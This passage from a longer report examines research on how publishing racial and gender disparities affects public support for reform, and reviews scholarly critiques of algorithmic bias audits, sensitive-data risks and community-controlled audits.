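*Racial Disparities in Incarceration* (Hetey and Eberhardt, 2014) studied voters during a real petition campaign in spring 2012 to soften California's "three-strikes" law. The law required at least 25 years in prison for a third felony, even shoplifting, if the first two were serious or violent. At a train station, a researcher showed 62 white voters a 40-second video of prisoners' mug shots. In one version 25% of the prisoners were Black, roughly the proportion among all California prisoners. In the other 45% were Black, roughly the proportion among people imprisoned under the law. The voters could then sign the petition. About 52% of those who saw the first version signed, compared with 27% of those who saw the second, although both groups thought the law was too harsh.

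This result is fragile. The percentages correspond to 15 of 29 people and 9 of 33. If the video made no difference, a gap this large would occur just under 5% of the time, and 5% is the usual cutoff for statistical significance in psychology. One more signature in the second group would have raised the probability to about 9%.

The second experiment gave a clearer result. In 2013, 164 white New Yorkers read online that either 40% or 60% of the state's prisoners were Black. Of those who read the 40% figure, 33% said they would have signed a petition to end the city's stop-and-frisk programme, compared with 12% of those who read the 60% figure. Hetey and Eberhardt think fear of crime explains part of the difference. But all four questions in their measure of fear mentioned stop-and-frisk, and one asked how justified the policy was, so the answers partly reflected support for it.

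Neither experiment had a group that saw no figure, which matters because people already overestimate the disparity. In a pilot study, participants guessed that 57% of American prisoners were Black, when the real share was nearly 40%. New Yorkers who read the 60% figure put their state's share at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read the 40% figure. The lower figure may therefore have changed more minds, in which case it could have raised support for reform while the higher one had very little effect. The experiments show that people shown a larger disparity supported reform less than people shown a smaller one, but not that campaigners would do better to publish nothing.

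Other research on criminal justice is mixed. *Structurally unjust* cites some studies in which evidence of racial disparities didn't change white Americans' policy preferences and others in which it made those preferences more punitive.

### Does it help to explain the cause?

Hetey and Eberhardt returned to the problem in *The Numbers Don't Speak for Themselves*, where they argue that bare figures can remind readers of a stereotype linking Black people with crime, and so give them a way to justify the disparity. Hetey told Stanford News (2018) that "simply presenting the numbers is not enough." She and Eberhardt suggest putting the numbers in context, challenging the stereotype and drawing attention to the institutions that produce the gap.

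An experiment on COVID-19 seemed to show that giving context could make matters worse. In *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*, Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022) randomly gave 1,505 white Americans one of three articles in autumn 2020. The first did not mention race, the second reported that the virus was hitting minorities harder, and the third reported this too but added that long-standing inequalities, such as poorer access to health care, had contributed.

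| Article | Knowledge of the causes (1–7) | Fear of COVID-19 (1–5) | Support for precautions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of race | 4.82 | 2.79 | 4.29 |
| Disparities only | 4.91 | 2.77 | 4.15 |
| Disparities and their causes | 5.07 | 2.66 | 4.05 |

Support for precautions such as masks was lower among people who read either article about disparities, and lowest among those whose article gave the causes. The differences were small, at most 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and readers of the two articles did not differ significantly in fear, support or empathy.

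The analysis probably also makes the explanation look more harmful than it was. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues adjusted their results for how much participants knew about the causes, but the third article had increased that knowledge. In their separate survey of 498 people, each extra point of knowledge was associated with about 0.30 points more support for precautions. If the same was true here, the adjustment removed a benefit of roughly 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.08 points, from the third article. Its total effect would then be about −0.16 instead of −0.24. The same correction to the second article gives about −0.11, so explaining the causes would have lowered support by only about 0.05 points.

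Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?* cites Harell and Lieberman's finding that information about racial disparities in COVID-19 deaths lowered support for public health measures among white Americans with racially biased views and raised it among those with less bias.

*Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 716 American participants read about a company whose hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Half of them first read two paragraphs about employers' past and present discrimination against Black applicants. Overall, this background made no difference to how fair people thought the algorithm was. But white participants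 who read it rated the algorithm's scores as less fair than white participants who didn't (an average of about −1.6 versus −1.3, on a scale from −3 to 3). Among other participants, those who read it rated the scores as fairer (about −1.2 versus −1.6) and were less inclined to say that the company should stop using the algorithm.

Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice can make an algorithm look more objective. An applicant who expects even worse treatment from a human recruiter could reasonably prefer a flawed algorithm. Only 127 of the 344 people in the second group were Black, so the result is not mainly about the people this algorithm disadvantaged. However, Lima and colleagues report that their main findings held when they divided participants more finely by race.

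They also told some participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions, and told others that algorithms can therefore repeat human biases. Neither explanation had much effect. This suggests that teaching the mirror argument may not be enough to turn anger at an algorithm into concern about society.

### Are people less angry at an algorithm?

The public usually hears about measured bias as a story about software, which may affect how people react. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave them lower ratings. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the screening, and others that a human resources specialist had. Among the 770 people in the main analysis, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for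 the algorithm and 73 for the human, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

Five replications by the same team found differences of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the true effect may be near the lower end. In two of the main studies, the researchers found no clear difference among the first few hundred participants and then recruited more. Adding participants this way makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers disclosed it, and the results still held after a statistical correction.

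Bigman and colleagues argue that people were less outraged by discrimination when it came from an algorithm than from a human because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. In one experiment, participants were as outraged at the algorithm as at a human when they were told that a company known for mistreating women had programmed it. Describing the company as egalitarian lowered their outrage.

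People who were less outraged did not always demand less of the company. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who read about an algorithm were somewhat less outraged, but they did not differ significantly from the others in how strongly they thought the company should apologise, carry out an audit or try to hire more women. In another study, participants who had heard about discrimination were about equally angry at the company whether it had used an algorithm or a person. Before they heard about it, they had been angrier at the company with the algorithm, simply because it used one.

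Later evidence conflicts with the explanation based on motive. Bigman also co-wrote *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), which reports four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. In a policing experiment, *Artificial fairness?* found no overall difference between an algorithm and a human in how fair people considered an officer's decision. People did consider the decision fairer when it turned out well, so the public may be more forgiving of a tool's bias if the police can credit the tool with preventing crime.

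### Recognising one's own bias

An algorithm might still help people admit to a bias they would otherwise deny. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, had participants make decisions and then judge how far factors such as race, gender or age had influenced those decisions. People saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own choices than in their own choices, even when the two were identical. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports the same result when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching another person's judgments, and among participants who were women or Black.

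Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in those of an algorithm trained on their own decisions, so they probably saw the bias more readily because the decisions no longer seemed to be theirs. A police department might get the same benefit by asking officers to review anonymous stop records that include some of their own.

Participants were also more likely to correct biased decisions when they believed an algorithm had made them. This is useful if an institution wants better decisions in its current cases. It is less clear that people who correct decisions they attribute to an algorithm go on to decide differently themselves, which they would have to do for seeing the algorithm's bias to reduce their own.

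### Which disparity, and whose fault?

The experiments suggest that people's responses depend on which gap they see. With the invented tool from the beginning of this report, a reader who learns only that police re-arrested more people in group A can conclude that group A is more dangerous, much as one Chicago officer did with arrest records. That conclusion is harder to draw if the reader also learns that, among people who were not re-arrested, group A had a higher rate of false alarms, because this compares people with the same recorded outcome.

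Prison populations are a disparity of the first kind, and seeing a larger disparity made white participants less willing to support reform. Lima and colleagues described the second kind, unequal scores for similarly qualified applicants. Their participants rated the algorithm as unfair in every condition and agreed that the company should change how it calculated scores, with an average of 1.95 on a scale from −3 to 3. The studies' topics and samples differ too much to properly test whether the kind of disparity matters, but the results are a reason to publish like-for-like comparisons where the data allow. Lima and colleagues did not ask whether participants would also support wider changes to hiring.

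Blame may also explain why context made white participants more critical in the hiring experiment but not in the COVID-19 experiment. The hiring text described employers who refused to hire Black applicants. The COVID-19 article mentioned inequalities but not who had caused them, and its readers may mainly have learned that the virus was more dangerous to other people. Participants' greater outrage at an algorithm from a sexist company fits this explanation, although they may simply have disliked the company.

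If people respond mainly to a culprit, it will be difficult to campaign against measured bias that has no clear culprit. Nobody intended the Toronto school boards' alphabetical order to delay Chinese-Canadian children. In Chicago, a campaign that blamed the gap on a few prejudiced officers would be easier to understand than one about decades of disinvestment, but it would probably be wrong about the cause.

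### Courts, agencies and campaigns

These results apply least directly to courts. A judge in a disparate-impact case has to rule on evidence from both sides, so a fall in public sympathy matters less. Claims of intentional discrimination are more likely to be affected. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men how much they agreed that a company was liable for intentional discrimination. Agreement averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated women lower and 67 when a person had. The difference is understandable because the claim requires intent, but it suggests that plaintiffs may need evidence about the people who chose the software. Real jurors, though, would hear much more evidence and discuss it with each other.

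Agency staff have to notice the bias before they can act on it. In a hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet* found that people responded to a biased system much as they did to one that made random mistakes. Those with more positive attitudes towards the applicants seemed more likely to notice the bias and corrected more of it. Others edited some scores without recognising a pattern. An agency that relies on staff to report bias could therefore miss it even while they correct individual cases, so it would be safer to compare results by group as well.

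Campaigns most resemble what the researchers tested, but a campaign can repeat its message, choose its audience and ask respected local people to deliver it. The participants in the prison and COVID-19 experiments were all white, so those results provide little evidence about whether learning of a disparity leads the communities it affects to organise. Most of the studies recorded opinions rather than actions, except the train station experiment, in which 62 voters could sign a real petition. Hetey and Eberhardt stopped collecting data when the campaign had enough signatures to put the change to a statewide vote.

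A campaign could run a better test by randomly assigning its supporters and undecided voters to receive different versions of a petition. One version would have no figures, one would give the raw disparity, and others would give a like-for-like comparison, either alone or with the name of the responsible body and a specific remedy. Comparing the number of signatures from each group would show whether the figures helped. The prison experiments could not show this because they had no group that saw no figures.

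## Does attention to bias protect the systems it criticises?

A campaign against a biased tool can win over the public and still end with an agency using a less biased version of the same tool. Some critics think this is the usual outcome, and that attention to bias therefore helps keep harmful systems in use. Others object to what bias research assumes about society, or to its effects on the people it studies.

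### Better versions of bad systems

Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, argued in 2018 that bias is real but a "captivating diversion". Nissenbaum had helped to start the field 22 years earlier by co-writing the classification of preexisting, technical and emergent bias. They say that companies present AI as inevitable, and that admitting to bias is a "strategic concession" that makes this story easier to accept. People then argue about how fair a system is and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. According to cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, Powles and Nissenbaum also want society to keep the option of stopping automated systems that seriously harm it.

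Powles and Nissenbaum give the example of a face-recognition system that works badly on women of colour. They think that correcting this by adding more pictures of these women to the training data mainly helps to perfect an instrument of surveillance. Whether they are right depends on who uses the system. A woman whose phone doesn't recognise her is better off after the correction. If police use the system to identify protesters, the correction makes her easier to track, though it also makes them less likely to arrest her for something another woman did. Error rates alone can't show which of these effects matters more.

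In *Beyond Debiasing*, written for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Balayn and Gürses (2021) point out that a harmful system can produce fair outputs. For example, a lender could offer exploitative loans to every ethnic group at the same rate. They also object that debiasing (technical changes to shrink a measured gap) lets the company that sells a system decide what counts as bias and how much to remove. The company can choose the data and the measure that give an "unbiased" result. The seller of the hypothetical tool with groups A and B could truthfully advertise that its flags were right 80% of the time in both groups, without mentioning the false alarms.

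The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, then left the subject, partly out of disillusionment. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness belongs to the whole process of making a decision, including the staff, the rules and the chance to appeal. An algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people. His example is COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its false alarm rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no gap. Courts could still have used it to jail people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that were hard to challenge.

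Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check the more basic question of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score.

A useless tool can pass some bias audits. Suppose a lottery replaced the invented tool and flagged 35 of the 100 people in each group. On average, it would flag 35% of the people in each group whom police did not re-arrest, so the gap between 20% and 5% would disappear. It would also miss 65% of the re-arrested people in each group. An auditor who compared only these error rates between groups would call this an improvement, even though the total number of false alarms would rise from 14 to about 45 and the number of re-arrested people caught would fall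 from 56 to about 25.

In *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 works that criticise or discuss technical approaches to fairness, Weinberg (2022) retells Rodrigo Ochigame's account of how the insurance industry responded when American civil rights and feminist activists challenged it for pricing policies by risk group. The industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a technical and apolitical matter, and the debate shifted from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate. This is good evidence that talk of fairness can protect a practice. It is weaker evidence that critics protect a practice when they measure bias themselves, because in this case the insurers shifted the debate.

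People can use the same measurement to demand that a system be removed. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after it turned out to be biased by gender, an example Narayanan himself gives. Chicago dropped its heat list after investigators criticised it as biased and inaccurate. Narayanan also accepts that companies and governments would not have acted in such cases without public scrutiny, and that it is hard to test whether small improvements forestall deeper reform. Balayn and Gürses still want bias audits as a first filter for harmful systems. They would have independent auditors examine a system's purpose as well as its outputs, let affected people trigger an audit, and let regulators ban systems that fail.

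Grill and colleagues warned that a framework could entrench a narrow idea of bias in law, and European law may have moved in that direction. Deman (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act is best understood as a product-safety law that treats bias technically, and that it is ill-suited to preventing discrimination, which is a legal and moral concept. Deman also finds a gap in how the Act deals with emergent bias, but thinks it can still support existing discrimination law.

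The objection therefore counts against treating a good bias score as permission to use a system. It applies to measuring bias itself only if the measurement draws attention away from other questions, and researchers can reduce that risk by measuring other things too. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. If people thought a month in jail was as bad as being robbed, jailing someone for a month to prevent one robbery would do more harm than good unless the robbery was certain. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention, which is an argument against the whole practice that doesn't depend on any racial gap.

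Refusing to measure bias would also leave the vendors' own audits unchallenged. A company that has passed an audit it designed would probably keep advertising the result even if its critics stopped measuring bias.

### Looking for a faulty part

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that work on algorithmic bias has inherited three weaknesses from American thinking about discrimination. The first is a search for somebody to blame. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman complained that courts looked for individual wrongdoers and narrow chains of cause and effect, so the law could not address the wider conditions behind discrimination. Hoffmann thinks researchers make the same mistake when they look for bad data or a bad algorithm instead of a wrongdoer.

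The second weakness is looking at one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who developed the idea of intersectionality, showed that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men in race claims and with white women in gender claims. Auditors can make the same mistake. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for jobs, and a tool shortlists 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. It has shortlisted half of each race and half of each gender, so separate audits by race and gender would find no disparity.

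An auditor can fix this by comparing all four groups. But Hoffmann doubts that adding subgroups is enough, because intersectionality is also about how institutions create categories and rank the people in them. She wants researchers to examine how some groups gain an advantage as well as how others lose out.

Finally, she complains that bias research concentrates on rights, opportunities and money, and has less to offer when the harm is an insult, as when Google returned degrading results for the search "black girls". Even an equal rate of mistakes can do unequal harm, since a richer person has more time and money to contest a wrong decision. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, likewise argues that concern about bias should draw on sociologists' knowledge of how society keeps reproducing inequality.

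Hoffmann says that these limits are not absolute and that she isn't offering a "fatal diagnosis". Using measured bias as evidence avoids some of the limits, because it means looking beyond the software for the causes of a gap. The measurements can also reveal an advantage. When nearly everyone who sees an advertisement for mechanics is a man, men are getting a benefit that women are not.

Her first complaint is harder to answer once people want a remedy, because one faulty part, such as the kidney formula, is easier to correct than harm with many causes. This is a reason to look for remedies outside the courts as well, but it doesn't justify leaving the kidney formula uncorrected.

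### The fish and the fishbowl

In *Racializing Algorithms*, the American law professor Jessica Eaglin (2023) criticises both people who want to abolish algorithms and those who want to improve them. She borrows an image from the novelist Toni Morrison, who described watching the fish in a bowl and then suddenly noticing the bowl. Eaglin thinks both camps focus on the fish, meaning the Black and Latino people whom risk tools affect, and overlook the bowl, meaning the ideas about race that made such tools seem sensible.

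Eaglin identifies three of these ideas, including that human prejudice is permanent, so only something nonhuman can overcome it. This makes racism look like a fact of nature. Another is that an algorithm is a cheap way to oppose racism. Eaglin replies that the government has covered much of the cost. From the late 1960s, a federal agency gave out billions of dollars for law enforcement, with a budget of over $1 billion in its largest year. Some of this money paid for databases of criminal records. Later programmes helped states automate their records, which now supply the data for risk tools. Thinking about punishment also suffered, because rehabilitation came to mean managing a person's risk efficiently.

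The third idea is that race is fixed. Eaglin thinks the legal debate over whether a tool may include race as an input treats race as a fact that exists before the law does anything. Mayson's proposal to weigh arrests differently by race is open to this criticism. If a developer simply enters "Black" as an input, the adjustment looks like a statement about Black people. But in her New Orleans example, the adjustment was based on how the police behaved, so a developer could document the same number as an estimate of how readily the police arrest people.

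Abolition has a similar gap, because a city can switch off a risk tool and still have judges who think of defendants mainly as risks. Eaglin expects that repeatedly worse scores for Black people on a supposedly neutral test will strengthen the belief that Black people are dangerous. The prison experiments are consistent with this, although they did not involve algorithms.

Eaglin offers no legal repair and admits that this may leave some readers unsatisfied. It is also hard to say what evidence would show that her approach was working, and a defendant with a hearing tomorrow needs something sooner. But her suggestion is fairly modest. She says both regulators and abolitionists can design their proposals to make the assumptions about race visible. For example, someone who publishes a gap in arrests could name the police decisions that might have produced it. Her objection, like Hoffmann's,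 is a reason to do more than measure, and it doesn't weaken the case for measuring.

### The risk of being counted

Sensitive data raise a more direct objection. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* draws on workshops with people from industry, academia, government and advocacy groups. It warns that collecting more data for the sake of fairness can create or worsen harm to marginalised people. The risks include surveillance, uses that people never agreed to, and private companies deciding what discrimination means. The data may also be unreliable, because many people leave such questions blank and guesses based on other information are often wrong.

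Going without the data also has risks, because discrimination can stay hidden and institutions can keep overlooking a small group they are supposed to serve. Balayn and Gürses note that European activists have long asked police and other institutions to keep statistics by identity to prove discrimination. They distinguish this from letting companies build systems that use race, and want hard limits on who can see sensitive data.

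An audit can also need much less data than a company might claim. In the earlier hiring example, 200 applicants in each age group were enough. An independent auditor could therefore work with a few hundred volunteers instead of a register of every applicant, though volunteers might not be typical.

The auditor doesn't even have to learn which volunteers belong to the group. Each person can toss a coin in private. After heads, they say truthfully whether they belong. After tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. If *g* is the share who really belong, the expected share of yes answers is

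0.25 + 0.5*g*.

Suppose 180 of 400 people whom a tool flagged (45%) answer yes, and so do 140 of 400 whom it did not flag (35%). These shares imply that the group makes up about 40% of the flagged people and 20% of the others. No single answer reveals for certain whether someone belongs to the group. However, the auditor needs roughly four to six times as many people for the same precision, and those people have to trust the procedure.

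These methods weaken the objection but don't remove it. If people could be arrested or deported merely for belonging to a group, even a small study might be too dangerous to carry out. Partnership on AI also thinks that collecting demographic data will probably do more harm than good when the system itself is the main problem, and gives pretrial detention scores as an example. That seems too strong as a general rule, because courts already hold some of the data and defendants may need it to challenge a score.

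### Proving the damage

Hiding each person's answer doesn't protect the group from what the result implies about it. Eve Tuck, an education researcher whose family comes from St. Paul Island in Alaska, addresses this problem in *Suspending Damage* (2009), an open letter to Indigenous, urban and other disenfranchised communities. She criticises what she calls damage-centred research, which documents harm to a community to win compensation or resources for it. The researchers usually mean well, but once they leave, the community may be left with no benefit and a picture of itself as broken.

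Tuck thinks this research follows the logic of lawsuits. In the 1940s, the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark found that young Black children preferred white dolls, and lawyers used the results in *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, compared the evidence to proof of injury: "If your car ran over my client, you'd have to pay up." Tuck doubts that this approach reliably works, asks whether the gains are worth the long-term harm of people thinking of themselves as damaged, and calls for a moratorium on such research.

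*Brown* shows that such evidence can contribute to a victory, though the doll test was only part of the case. Measuring bias has also had mixed results, as in the kidney and Facebook cases. The Chicago participant who refused to introduce the interviewers to anyone else had already decided how to answer Tuck's question.

Tuck accepts that research once needed to expose terrible living conditions. She also reports a reply from her friend Sandy Grande, who sees some of the same narratives as stories of colonisation. The important thing for Grande is that the account includes those who caused the harm. Tuck's alternative, desire-based research, would record a community's wisdom and hopes along with its pain. In *Collaborative Indigenous Research is a way to repair the legacy*, Tuck (2022) presents collaboration with Indigenous communities as a way to repair the harm that earlier research did.

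An audit of an algorithm has one advantage over the doll test in that it can locate the damage in the institution. A false alarm rate measures the tool's mistakes, not the character of the people it flagged. But this doesn't answer the complaint that communities have to keep proving what they already know.

Agreeing on the consequences before an audit is one way to limit the demand for proof. A community organisation could refuse to take part unless the city promised to suspend the tool if, for example, one group's false alarm rate was more than twice another's. The vendor might then aim for a ratio just below two, as employers can aim to just meet the 80% rule. Even so, residents would know what they could gain before they gave up any time or information. If the city would not promise anything and already had enough evidence to act, another study would be hard to justify.

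### Who controls the measurement?

Communities can sometimes reduce the last two risks by running the research themselves. In *R Words*, Tuck and Yang defend refusal both as a response to researchers and as a method within research, so that people can decide what outsiders may learn. For an audit, this could mean that residents choose the question, decide who holds the data and can end the study.

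Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, tried to make such audits easier. Their earlier research in Seattle had found that city staff did not think any of the city's surveillance technologies were algorithmic, although several used machine learning. The team first planned a toolkit for government employees, but a civil rights organisation persuaded them to design it for community organisers. The toolkit contains a flowchart for recognising an algorithm, a list of questions about how it might fail, and an interactive demonstration of face recognition. The questions also cover harm that a system can do when it works correctly, and the team wanted people to ask whether even perfectly accurate face recognition belongs in a democracy. This is a direct reply to Powles and Nissenbaum, since the toolkit deals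 with both a system's errors and whether it should exist.

During the design process, data scientists wanted precise descriptions of the methods, but these descriptions easily overwhelmed the community organisers. A simple toolkit can help residents question officials, but they would still need a statistician and access to records to measure a gap in error rates.

Recent published examples of communities controlling a whole audit seem scarce. In January 2026 the EESC, the advisory committee that represents employers, workers and civil society in the EU, credited civil society organisations with a key role in putting rules on AI into practice. Most of its examples are conferences and professional campaign groups such as European Digital Rights. These groups can be very effective, but the people a system scores do not necessarily control them.

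Groups that control the publication of their audits can mislead readers by publishing selectively. Suppose a coalition audits 20 fair tools, using the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The chance that at least one shows a significant gap is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the coalition publishes only that one, it will mislead readers. Companies can mislead in the opposite direction by publishing only the audits they pass. A community could keep its right to refuse and still be believed if it decided, before seeing any results, which findings it would publish and which personal details it would withhold.

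It would also have to settle who can refuse on whose behalf. Chicago's residents disagree about police technology, and they would probably disagree about auditing it. An organisation can keep its own members' data out of a study, but it has a weaker claim to stop neighbours who want the figures from collecting their own data.
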